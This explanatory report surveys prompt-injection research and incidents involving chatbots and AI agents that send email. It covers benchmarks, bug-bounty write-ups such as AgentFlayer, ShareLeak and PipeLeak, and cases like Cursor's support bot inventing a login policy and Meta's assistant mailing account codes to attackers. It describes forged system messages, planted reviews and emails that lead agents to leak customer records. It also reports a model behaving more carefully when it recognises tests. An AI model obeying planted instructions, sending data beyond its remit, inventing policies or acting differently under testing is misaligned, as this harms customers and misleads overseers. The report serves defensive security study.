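These totals come from the paper's detailed results. Its running text gives success rates of 20 to 100% for ordinary messages, depending on the provider, but in the detailed results OpenAI's models averaged at most 0.2 successes in ten runs, or 2%. The 20% may be a mistake for 2%.

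Results also varied between models from the same provider. The attack worked in all 30 runs with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in two of 30 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in none with Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4 followed the same instructions every time they came in a forged assistant message. A shop that chose this model for its resistance would lose that protection if its plugin accepted forged conversations.

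### Why stricter prompts did not protect the tool

The stricter prompts did work against a different attack, in which a visitor tried to make the sales chatbot write a computer program. In response to ordinary messages, the chatbot wrote a program in 11 of 110 runs with the loosest prompt and in none of the 220 runs with the two stricter prompts.

A request for a program is plainly outside a sales agent's job, so a rule against unrelated tasks covers it. Posting notifications is part of the job, and the attacker changed only where the notice went and what it contained. The system prompt had no rule about either. Those limits were in a separate block of instructions for the tool, which stayed the same in all three versions. Kaya and colleagues conclude that strengthening the system prompt and strengthening a tool's instructions are largely separate tasks. When they rewrote the tool's instructions,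 success rates fell by 40 to 75%, but many attacks still worked.

In some settings, stricter prompts came with more misuse. Forged system messages, which only OpenAI's models accept in the middle of a conversation, succeeded in 30% of runs with the loosest prompt, 40% with the stricter one and 60% with the strictest. GPT-4.1 misused the tool in one of ten runs with the loosest prompt, none with the stricter one and all ten with the strictest. The stricter and strictest prompts differ only in a ban on programming, which has no obvious connection with Slack. Ten runs is a small number, but a change from zero to ten is unlikely to be chance. An owner who edits one sentence of a system prompt would therefore be wise to test the tools again.

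A rule to discuss only bicycles would probably stop visitors from using Larkfield Cycles' chatbot for their homework, but it would do little against Viktor, because his message is about bicycle brakes.

Attacks on an email tool could succeed more or less often than 38% of the time. Kaya and colleagues wrote five versions of each attack and used the one that worked best in a trial on some of the models. They wanted to compare plugins and prompts rather than find the strongest attack, and a determined attacker would keep rewording the request. The Slack tool also left only two values open, and its notices stayed inside the company. A free-form email tool gives an attacker more to manipulate, but a model might be less likely to comply when the message would go to a stranger.

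### A planted review

Kaya and colleagues used the same simulated shop to test indirect injection. They added a product review containing instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. An innocent customer then asked about the product. The attack succeeded if the chatbot ran the search and gave the customer links from it.

The attack's success depended heavily on where the software put the review. When the software passed the review to the model in the tool role, as providers recommend, the attack worked in about 9% of runs. When it added the review to the end of the system prompt, as several real plugins do, the attack worked in about 34%. Given the same review, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instructions in two of 60 runs with the tool role and in 49 of 60 with the system prompt.

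The paper suggests that more capable models are better at following the system prompt, including any text that should not be there. If a shop's plugin puts reviews in the system prompt, upgrading the model could therefore make the shop easier to attack.

### Assistants that handle mail

Researchers have tested indirect injection more thoroughly on personal assistants that read and send mail. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment that combines 97 ordinary tasks, such as summarising emails or paying a bill, with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In each case, the assistant encountered planted instructions while working on the user's task. Software then checked whether the assistant had carried out the attacker's goal, for example by emailing a security code to the attacker's address.

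GPT-4o was the strongest in ordinary use of the models studied in detail. It carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases when the planted text named both the user and the model correctly. A wrong name cut the rate to about 23%. The attack's success also depended on its goal. The assistant never completed an attack that required it to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details, because it usually did only one of the two.

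One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested made the assistant choose the tools it needed for the user's task, and give up the rest, before it read any outside text. An assistant that only had to summarise emails would give up the sending tool, so a planted instruction could not make it send anything. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 7.5%. But the defence could not help in 17% of the test cases, because the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The bicycle shop is in the same position, because its chatbot needs the email tool to answer Ines.

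*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in prompt injection by email. Contestants wrote an email to a user whose assistant could read and send email. When the user asked the assistant for a summary or a fact, the contestant's email had to make it send a specific message to a specific address. In the hardest version, that message had to contain a profit forecast from another email. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts between December 2024 and April 2025.

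Many of the successful emails read like ordinary office mail. One was a friendly note from a supposed colleague who asked for a confirmation to be sent quickly and promised pizza and beer in return. A filter would have trouble telling it from a real request, since real work emails also contain instructions.

Each attack had to get through several stages to succeed. In the first phase, the assistant found and read about 362,000 of the 371,000 emails. The defences missed about 180,000 of those, but only 7,200 of these made the model use its sending tool, and only 3,000, less than 1% of all attempts, produced exactly the message and recipient the attacker wanted.

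About 19% of the emails that the defences caught made the model use the tool, compared with 4% of those that got through. Contestants had to write instructions forceful enough for the model to follow but inconspicuous enough to escape detection, and these aims conflicted.

Some teams succeeded by persisting, despite the low success rate per email. Teams that eventually defeated a text classifier, a program trained to recognise attacks, needed 89 attempts on average. Those that defeated a second language model that judged each email needed an average of 506. On the hardest version with GPT-4o mini, 60% of the teams that tried got past the classifier, and 17% got past all the defences combined. With the same model, no team got past the combined defences in the second phase, after they had been improved.

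Contestants learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded but never saw the assistant's reply. A visitor to a public chatbot sees every reply and can use it to adjust the next message. However, the contest had no penalty for failure, whereas a company can block a visitor who keeps trying.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks on models that had not been part of the contest. The unauthorised tool call succeeded in 58% of cases with GPT-4o, 47% with GPT-5 mini and 23% with GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. In older tests of AI agents, the rate for GPT-5 was no more than 0.2%. Those tests used small sets of attacks built from fixed templates, which made the model look safer than it was.

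The researchers also had a language model write 500 new attacks based on the techniques they had collected. Of these, 90 (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. Nobody refined the attacks that failed, so an attacker could achieve higher rates. The difference between the models matters to small companies, which have good reason to choose a smaller model for a chatbot because it costs less per message.

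### Results for newer models

The models in Kaya and colleagues' experiments and in AgentDojo are now several generations old. Newer ones are much harder to manipulate with planted text.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer to the user. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

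Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so the authors regard their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study multi-turn attacks, which any visitor to a public chatbot can try.

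The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the contest. A rate per attempt therefore needs to be read together with the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Attempts on the same model are not fully independent, because attacks always fail on some tasks and succeed easily on others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, in which a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 34% and 63%.

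By July 2026 the rates were much lower. Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection now had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering programming, tool use and work in graphical interfaces. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give these results for attackers with 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
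|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. When Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, faced the same test, less than half as many attacks succeeded against Opus 5. The exact size of the improvement since Opus 4.5 is uncertain because the figures for that model may come from a different set of attacks.

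The ranking of providers by resistance has also changed. OpenAI's models were the most resistant in the notification experiment, where attacks succeeded against Anthropic's in about a third of runs. In the 2026 comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5. The two experiments tested different attacks, and a company that chose a provider based on the older one could have ended up with a more vulnerable model.

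Results for one model also vary with its task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded one time in six, and the success rate rose to 79% over 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the latter rate to 57%.

Opus 5 did much better in tests with a web browser. The Decoder reports that attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone and in none of 129 scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. One safeguard searches incoming text for hidden instructions, and another can block a dangerous action before it happens. Without these safeguards, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.93% of the time, although it did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The zero rate applies to Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Cowork, and a shop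 whose plugin only calls the model does not automatically get the same protection.

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have since followed these models, and progress has probably continued. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including those from human testers trying to make it misbehave. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), resistance to jailbreaking got worse while OpenAI was developing GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and the company had to adjust the models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model is more careful in tests than in ordinary use, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

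The newer contests and benchmarks described here concentrate on instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads. They are useful for judging the danger from a planted review, but less so for judging the danger from Viktor, who types his request openly and is the user the chatbot is meant to help. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also reports better resistance to direct injection, but a test of that kind needs a request the model can recognise as unauthorised, and Viktor's looks like any other customer's.

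## Security tests of commercial products

The models in those contests and benchmarks worked in simulated shops and mailboxes. Security researchers also attack commercial products and the chatbots that companies run. They report their findings to the owner, who may pay them a reward called a bug bounty. One successful attack proves that an outsider's text can lead to an email the company never intended, but it is not evidence of how many companies are exposed, because testers choose promising targets, keep trying until something works and publish what worked.

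### Live customer service bots

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, tested customer service bots that companies were using and presented the results at DEF CON 34, a hacking conference. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the work earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends, without automated scanning.

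The easiest abuse needed only the transcript function, which many chatbots have whether or not they use a language model. A visitor can type a misleading message into the chat, as Viktor did, and have the transcript sent to someone else from the company's support address. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire think most security teams would treat such a report as useful information rather than a flaw that needs prompt repair. A team looking for stolen data or hijacked accounts will find neither, because the abuse harms the recipient.

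One chatbot had a more serious weakness. It emailed transcripts to customers, who could continue the conversation by replying, and it identified the sender by the From line of the incoming email. De Ceukelaire put the victim's address in that line and, with a simple request in the text, got the chatbot to send the victim a phishing message from the company's real support address.

The attack combined a forged email with a genuine one. DMARC can expose the forgery, but only if the victim's domain uses it, the company's mail server checks incoming messages and the chatbot's software acts on the result. A company that has set up sender authentication only for its outgoing mail does not have this protection. Confirming a customer's address at the start of a chat is also not enough if the chatbot later accepts forged mail from that address.

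A forged sender can do more damage when the bot has access to customer accounts. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire mention bots that could change profile details, show billing statements or transfer money. In some instances the attacker could also get a copy of the bot's reply to the customer, including the customer's data. Sender authentication did not always help, because the mail server could verify one address in a message while the bot looked up the account under another. To prevent this, the bot should use only the address that the server verified. The same kind of parsing mismatch can defeat a check on the "to" field, and the remedy is similar.

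Bots that read a whole support mailbox create a further risk, because other services send password resets and login codes there. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how a forged email could get such a bot to pass the next code to an outsider, who could then take over the company's account with the service that sent it. They liken the method to the "Ticket Trick" of 2017. They expect it to work on any bot with similar access but name no company where it has worked.

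These tests are good evidence that real companies were exposed, since the bots were live and their owners paid for the reports, but they do not establish how many. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that "most" transcript services were open to some form of sender forgery, but do not say how many they tried. The $50,000 covers everything in the talk, including attacks on telephone support and login codes, so the share paid for email misuse is unknown.

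### A replica of McKinsey's agent

In late October 2024 Microsoft published a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Clients emailed their requests to a mailbox that the agent monitored. For each request, the agent looked up the client's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person a summary, without any employee having to act.

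Zenity, the security company that had searched the internet for public Copilot Studio agents, built a smaller version of McKinsey's agent to attack. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a report in two posts, describes the work. Zenity wrote the replica's instructions, gave it a file of about ten rows that matched customer accounts with staff, and connected it to customer records in Salesforce. The replica ran on the real Copilot Studio, with Microsoft's protections. Zenity did not attack McKinsey's own agent, which may have had safeguards that the video did not show.

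The researchers first found out what the agent could do. They emailed instructions to the mailbox, and the agent replied to the outside address with the names of its knowledge sources, the files it could consult. When they altered the email slightly, the agent listed its tools, including one for sending email, one for fetching Salesforce records and an internal search tool that Copilot Studio does not normally show to outsiders.

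Neither reply contained customer data, but together they gave the researchers the exact names they needed. According to Zenity Labs' second post, the researchers then sent an email naming the staff file, and the agent mailed back its contents. Another email told the agent to fetch customer records and send those too. Zenity Labs writes of leaking the "entire CRM", the customer database, but the email the agent sent back held dozens of records, as many as would fit. Nobody at the company that received the researchers' emails had to open or approve anything.

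The replica only needed to write to colleagues, but its email tool accepted any address. If the tool had accepted only company addresses, the agent could still have misread the emails, but the records would have stayed inside the company. Zenity instead recommends a list of senders who may trigger an agent. That suits an internal mailbox but not a public one, because new customers write from unknown addresses. De Ceukelaire's forged emails also show that such a list is only as reliable as the check that verifies each sender.

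Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty of $8,000. When Zenity repeated its attacks the day after the fix, they no longer worked. Microsoft did not explain what it had changed, but the researchers concluded from their tests that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions. The agent could still read mail from strangers, fetch customer records and write to any address.

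Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), a commentary from outside the security business, expresses an instinctive suspicion of researchers' reports because many exaggerate to promote the company behind them. It takes this report seriously because Microsoft did. That is a sensible test, and it confirms that the product had the flaw, but not that McKinsey's agent, or any other customer's, would have leaked its data.

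### ShareLeak

On 15 April 2026, Capsule Security, a new company that sells protection for AI agents, published two more attacks in which an agent emailed out data. In both, the attacker submitted text through a form.

Capsule named the first vulnerability ShareLeak. It affected Copilot Studio agents that process forms submitted through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within a company. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) gives the fullest account. An attacker entered text imitating a system-role message into a public comment field. In Capsule's tests, Copilot Studio added this text to the agent's instructions without cleaning it first. The agent then looked up customer data in the company's SharePoint lists and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and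 Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the data could include names, addresses and phone numbers.

Kaya and colleagues had found small website plugins that gave outsiders' text the authority of the system role. ShareLeak shows that a large vendor's product could have a similar fault.

Two protections failed in Capsule's tests. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the email still went out. Data loss prevention, software that watches for confidential material leaving a company, did not react because the agent had used a permitted Outlook action.

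### The January 2026 patch

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. Accounts differ on whether the patch worked. The website Claw Times reported that it did not fully prevent data theft, and the headline of VentureBeat's article can suggest the same. But in the article, "exfiltrated anyway" means that data was taken during Capsule's testing even though safety mechanisms had flagged the request. The article mentions no test after the patch.

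Two sources support the view that the patch worked. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the entry for CVE-2026-21520 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and lists an official fix. Help Net Security's report on Capsule's launch, *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026), also describes ShareLeak as patched, even though Capsule would have had good reason to publicise a failed patch. Microsoft runs Copilot Studio on its own servers, so it could install the fix without any action by customers.

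The claim that ShareLeak still worked after it was patched therefore seems to be a misreading. But the evidence that the patch worked is weaker than the evidence for the fix to Zenity's attack, because Zenity repeated its test after the fix and none of these accounts mentions Capsule doing so. The patch may also have stopped only the attack that Capsule reported.

### PipeLeak

The second attack, PipeLeak, affected Salesforce's Agentforce. As with ForcedLeak, the attacker planted instructions in a public form for potential customers, known as leads, and an employee later triggered the instructions by asking the agent to review the entry. The agent then emailed other leads' records to the attacker. CSO Online reports that a single form submission could extract many records.

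PipeLeak avoided the restriction on web addresses that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak, because the data left through an email action that the agent was authorised to use. The employee who had asked about the lead saw no sign that anything had been sent. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the tests reached no limit on the amount of data. Salesforce acknowledged the flaw, but Capsule is the only source for the claim about the amount of data.

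Salesforce called the exfiltration route "configuration-specific" and pointed out that customers could require a person to confirm an agent's actions. Capsule objected that the defaults were insecure and that an agent whose every step needs approval is hardly an agent. Capsule has an interest in this argument because it sells an automatic alternative to human approval. But its point about defaults holds, since customers who don't know of the danger have no reason to turn on an optional check. When Capsule published its findings, Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor a public advisory. Claw Times reports that Salesforce later said it had fixed the problem and made confirmation the default for agents' emails.

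### Entry points and sending functions

| Test | Entry point | Sending function | What was at risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Ceukelaire's tests | Chat window, or email with a forged sender | Transcripts and replies from the support address | Recipients of false messages, customers' account data | Companies paid over $50,000 for all the findings together |
| Zenity's replica | Email to a customer service mailbox | Email tool that accepted any address | A staff file and customer records | Microsoft issued a fix in two months and paid $8,000 |
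| ShareLeak | Comment field in a form | Outlook action | Customers' names, addresses and phone numbers | Microsoft issued a fix in 52 days and a CVE number |
| PipeLeak | Public form for sales leads | Agentforce email action | Records of sales leads, in bulk | Salesforce blamed configuration, then remedied the scenario |

All of the entry points exist for strangers to use, so a company could close them only by giving up the service. In the three thefts of company records, the agent sent the data to an address it had no legitimate reason to write to. VentureBeat therefore advises companies to let such agents write only to addresses within the organisation. This restriction would not suit a chatbot that answers customers. When De Ceukelaire made a bot send a phishing message, the recipient was legitimate and only the content was wrong. Larkfield Cycles, whose chatbot has no customer database,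 is much more exposed to this kind of phishing than to the thefts.

Severity ratings can hide this difference. The 7.5 for ShareLeak reflects a high loss of confidentiality (exposed data) and no loss of integrity (unauthorised changes). Microsoft chose the integrity rating even though the attack made an agent send an email that its owner never wanted. Viktor's false recall notice exposes no data, so it would probably score low on the same scale.

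### Later attacks on repaired products

After Microsoft's first fix, Zenity warned that attackers would find wordings that the new filter missed. Capsule found ShareLeak in the same product seven months later. This fits the warning but does not prove it right, because ShareLeak used a form and Microsoft may have designed the filter only for email.

Capsule also described attacks that split an instruction across several messages, each of which looks harmless. A filter that examines messages one at a time will miss these attacks. The press accounts give no success rates for them.

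In June 2026 Zenity reported SalesBleed, a new attack on Agentforce that, like ForcedLeak, began with instructions in a public form for leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* explains that the agent put company names and deal sizes into web addresses, rather than emails, and that these addresses got past the restriction introduced after ForcedLeak. Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August, and Zenity published the attack on 24 September. Both of Salesforce's fixes blocked a way for data to leave, but strangers' text continued to reach the agent through the form.

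Filters for injected instructions were still failing at the end of 2026. On 3 December, Cato AI Labs published three attacks, which it called ReLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for employees. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a malicious email could make the assistant retrieve confidential information and send it to an outside server, and Microsoft's protection against injected instructions did not stop it. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails. Microsoft had patched all three vulnerabilities by mid-November.

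Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle support requests. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how he added a sentence to a support ticket asking any AI agent that read it to email him data from someone else's ticket. The agent handling the ticket passed the task to other agents that could read records and send email, and they carried it out. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and warned customers but left communication between agents on by default.

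ServiceNow's position is partly reasonable, because the agents had permission for each step. But customers who wait for a patch will not get one. A company that compares products by their published vulnerabilities could also be misled, because a vendor that issues CVE numbers will look less secure than one that classes the same behaviour as a feature.

### The testers' interests and evidence of real attacks

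Zenity, Capsule, AppOmni and Cato sell security products, and Intigriti earns money from bug bounty programmes. Capsule published its findings on the day it announced $7 million in funding. Each company benefits if readers are alarmed, which may explain phrases such as "entire CRM" for a few dozen records. Help Net Security called ShareLeak critical in its report on Capsule's launch, but Microsoft scored it 7.5, which is in the "high" band. Microsoft and Salesforce benefit if flaws in their products seem minor, so a flaw that they confirm and repair is well established.

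The sellers' advice deserves more caution than their findings. Capsule's product uses small language models to judge every tool call before it runs. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Elia Zaitsev, told VentureBeat that judging an agent's intent will only sometimes work and that observing what the agent does is better. CrowdStrike sells a product that observes what agents do. Neither company's account includes a measurement of how many attacks its approach would stop.

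None of these tests shows that criminals have used the same routes. In January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment listing exploitation as "none" to the ShareLeak record. Cato was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak. Even so, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes Capsule's findings as an incident with actual harm. It states that the flaws "were exploited in practice", apparently because the software that generated it misclassified a demonstration as an attack. A count of incidents based on such a database would include this test.

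The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none, because when an agent mails out customer records, the log records a permitted action. The commentary by Office 365 IT Pros compares finding the one harmful entry to looking for a needle in a haystack. VentureBeat advised companies to search their logs for the period between Capsule's discovery of ShareLeak and the patch, but the flaw must have existed before Capsule found it, so a thorough search would have to start earlier.

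## Incidents at companies

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals making a company's website chatbot email third parties. Heaton (2026) warned businesses about the danger in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, using an example from De Ceukelaire's bug bounty tests. But parts of such an attack have occurred separately outside tests. A support bot emailed customers a false statement, strangers inserted their own words into companies' automatic emails to victims, and an AI support assistant sent account codes to the wrong people.

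### A login policy that did not exist

In April 2025 some users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that switching between computers logged them out. Those who contacted customer support got an email from "Sam", a bot. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the email called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but Cursor had no such policy. According to a deleted Reddit post quoted by eWeek, the email said that each subscription covered one device as a "core security feature".

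Nobody had attacked the bot, and it was replying to customers who had asked for help, so neither a filter for injected instructions nor a check on recipients would have caught the mistake. The invented policy was believable because it explained the problem the customers had reported. An employee reviewing the draft would have needed to know the company's real policy to notice the error.

The actual cause was a race condition, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which relays a report by The Register. In this type of programming error, the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Here it created unwanted sessions on slow connections. The bot had therefore told customers who were reporting a bug that the software was working as intended.

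One user's posts on Reddit and Hacker News spread quickly among developers. Some said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and others complained about the lack of transparency. Goldman gives no figures for the false emails or the cancellations.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologised on Reddit and confirmed that customers could use Cursor on several machines. On Hacker News he added that the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now clearly labelled AI responses in its email support, though AI would still write the first reply. The company also fixed the logout fault.

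The label addresses one of the main complaints. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a bot. Customers who know this are more likely to question a surprising answer. But a labelled bot can still invent a rule and send it to a customer in the company's name. Air Canada's chatbot made a similar error when it described a refund policy that did not exist.

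### Ticket confirmations with a stranger's subject line

Zendesk sells software for handling customer requests. In October 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs received thousands of emails within a few hours from companies that use it, including Discord, NordVPN, Tinder and The Washington Post (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Some subject lines warned of a police investigation into his website, while others insulted him. The emails came from the companies' own domains, and a reply to one from The Washington Post would have gone to help@washpost.com.

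The abuse needed no language model. It worked in four steps:

1. The abuser submitted a support request to a company, giving the victim's email address as his own and choosing the subject.
2. The help desk opened a ticket without checking who owned the address.
3. An automatic rule, which Zendesk calls a trigger, sent an acknowledgement to that address.
4. A placeholder in the acknowledgement's template copied the ticket's subject into the email.

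The abuser could not see the ticket afterwards and had no need to. As with Viktor's chat transcript, ordinary software did the sending.

Zendesk wrote in a notice about the emails that this was "not a Zendesk vulnerability" but a possible side effect of letting unverified users submit requests. It advised companies to remove certain placeholders from their first replies and to accept tickets only from users they had added. Removing the placeholders has little downside, since an acknowledgement does not need to repeat the subject of the request. It would not stop a flood of emails, but it would keep the abuser's message out of them. The second measure is hard to adopt for a shop that wants to hear from new customers.

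Zendesk already limited how many requests a person could create at once, but the limits failed in Krebs's case, perhaps because the abuser spread the requests over hundreds of companies. Zendesk described the attack to KrebsOnSecurity as "distributed, many-against-one".

A larger wave of emails began on 18 January 2026. People around the world received hundreds each, according to the Russian magazine Хакер (2026), which summarised a report by BleepingComputer. The senders included Discord, Dropbox, Riot Games and the labour and tax departments of Tennessee. Many subject lines imitated legal notices or orders to remove content. Dropbox and the games company 2K told recipients to ignore the messages. 2K said anyone can open a ticket without an account or a verified address, so that support is easy to reach. It added that it never acts on an account without instructions from the account's confirmed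 owner.

The security firm Malwarebytes reports in *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* that the links in the emails it saw were genuine and led to the companies' own ticket systems. The firm could only guess at the spammers' motive. Zendesk responded by monitoring more closely and adding limits designed to detect unusual activity and stop it sooner.

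The emails returned in early February. TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* concluded that the new protections were not working. Many of the new emails asked people to activate an account, according to a BleepingComputer summary reproduced in *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team. This suggests that some help desks had started to confirm an address before opening a ticket.

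Confirming addresses is a sensible defence, but the confirmation request is itself an email to whatever address a stranger has typed. This keeps a false message from reaching the victim only if the request contains none of the stranger's words. To prevent a flood of requests, someone also has to limit how many each address receives across all companies. Zendesk can count them because it runs the help desks, whereas a single company sees only the few it sends.

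Infosecurity Magazine's *Mail Bombing Attacks Fuel IT Helpdesk Impersonation Scams* describes a campaign that the security company Fortra was still tracking in November 2026. Attackers entered victims' addresses in newsletter and registration forms on many websites, which produced about 1,000 emails a day. They then called the victims through Microsoft Teams, posed as their company's IT staff and offered to stop the flood, but were trying to take over an account or a computer. Fortra saw some signs that an AI agent was finding the forms. Nothing connects this campaign with the Zendesk waves, but it shows one reason to flood an inbox with messages that contain no malicious links.

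The Zendesk emails also suggest that a chatbot's owner could easily overlook an indirect way for it to send email. Suppose Larkfield Cycles replaced its chatbot's email tool with one that opens help desk tickets. None of the chatbot's tools would then send email directly. But if the help desk emails an acknowledgement of every new ticket, Viktor could still give the chatbot a stranger's address and a subject about recalled brakes, and the help desk would email her the warning and the shop's name.

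### Scam phone numbers in genuine emails

Other criminals have used automatic emails for more obvious fraud. Help Net Security's *Attackers abuse legitimate platforms to deliver phishing emails that pass authentication checks* (2026) reports on research by Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group. In one case, Dell sent someone a genuine order confirmation for $736.09 of software they had never bought. The attacker had entered the word "Helpline" and a phone number in a field that Dell's system copied into the email's delivery details. The email passed its DKIM and DMARC checks. A worried recipient who called the number would reach the scammers.

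Talos found about 1,400 such messages in two campaigns, which abused the order systems of Dell and the office supplier Staples. Over the past year, Talos had seen attackers misuse more than 25 legitimate platforms, including some AI services. Kaspersky, another security company, describes a similar scam in which attackers created organisations on OpenAI's platform and sent team invitations. The invitations came from OpenAI's real addresses and could lead people to scam links or fraudulent phone numbers.

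These scams closely resemble Viktor's false recall notice. They may also help explain why confirmed chatbot cases are missing. A form copies the attacker's text every time, while a language model sometimes refuses, so criminals who have a suitable form gain little from using a chatbot instead. However, some chatbot cases could be mistaken for ordinary phishing, because a recipient usually can't tell whether a model or a template produced an email.

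Talos advises companies to reject or flag phone numbers, web addresses and line breaks in fields where they don't belong. This works well for a delivery address but less well for the body of a chatbot's email, because the customer may have asked for a phone number.

### Codes sent to the wrong person

Many online services verify an email address by sending it a code or a link. This is secure only if unauthorized people can't read mail sent to that address. In 2017 De Ceukelaire showed that they often could read mail sent to companies' support addresses, and called his method the Ticket Trick.

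De Ceukelaire began with GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. Anyone with a gitlab.com email address could join its internal Slack workspace. GitLab also let users create entries in their projects by emailing a unique gitlab.com address. He gave Slack one of these addresses as his own. According to his account, quoted in Bram.us' *Ticket Trick*, the verification email then appeared as an entry in his project, with the link he needed to enter the workspace.

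SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws* reports that a researcher used a helpdesk flaw to get into dozens of organisations and believed it could affect hundreds. The flaw let outsiders read mail sent to an address that other services accepted as proof of employment. The headline of The Next Web's *This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk* (2017) gives the larger number as companies he had entered. SecurityWeek's account is more cautious and separates the break-ins from the estimate. The incident was a researcher's disclosure, not a criminal attack. It involved no language model and did not make any company send a false email.

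Criminals exploited a different weakness in Meta's AI support assistant in 2026. On 31 May, instructions for taking over Instagram accounts began to spread on Telegram. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes a video in which the attacker first used an internet connection that appeared to be near the account owner's home. He requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker set a new password. In *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, Paganini (2026) notes that the attackers never needed access to the victims' inboxes.

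The hackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also said they had taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Meta told the state of Maine that attackers had probably hijacked 20,225 accounts, according to Roth in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts.

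The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at the new address, which was his own. A code sent to the address already on the Instagram account would have tested whether he owned the account. Similarly, if a shop asked chatbot visitors to confirm their addresses, that would stop Viktor from writing to a stranger, but it would not entitle him to see another customer's orders.

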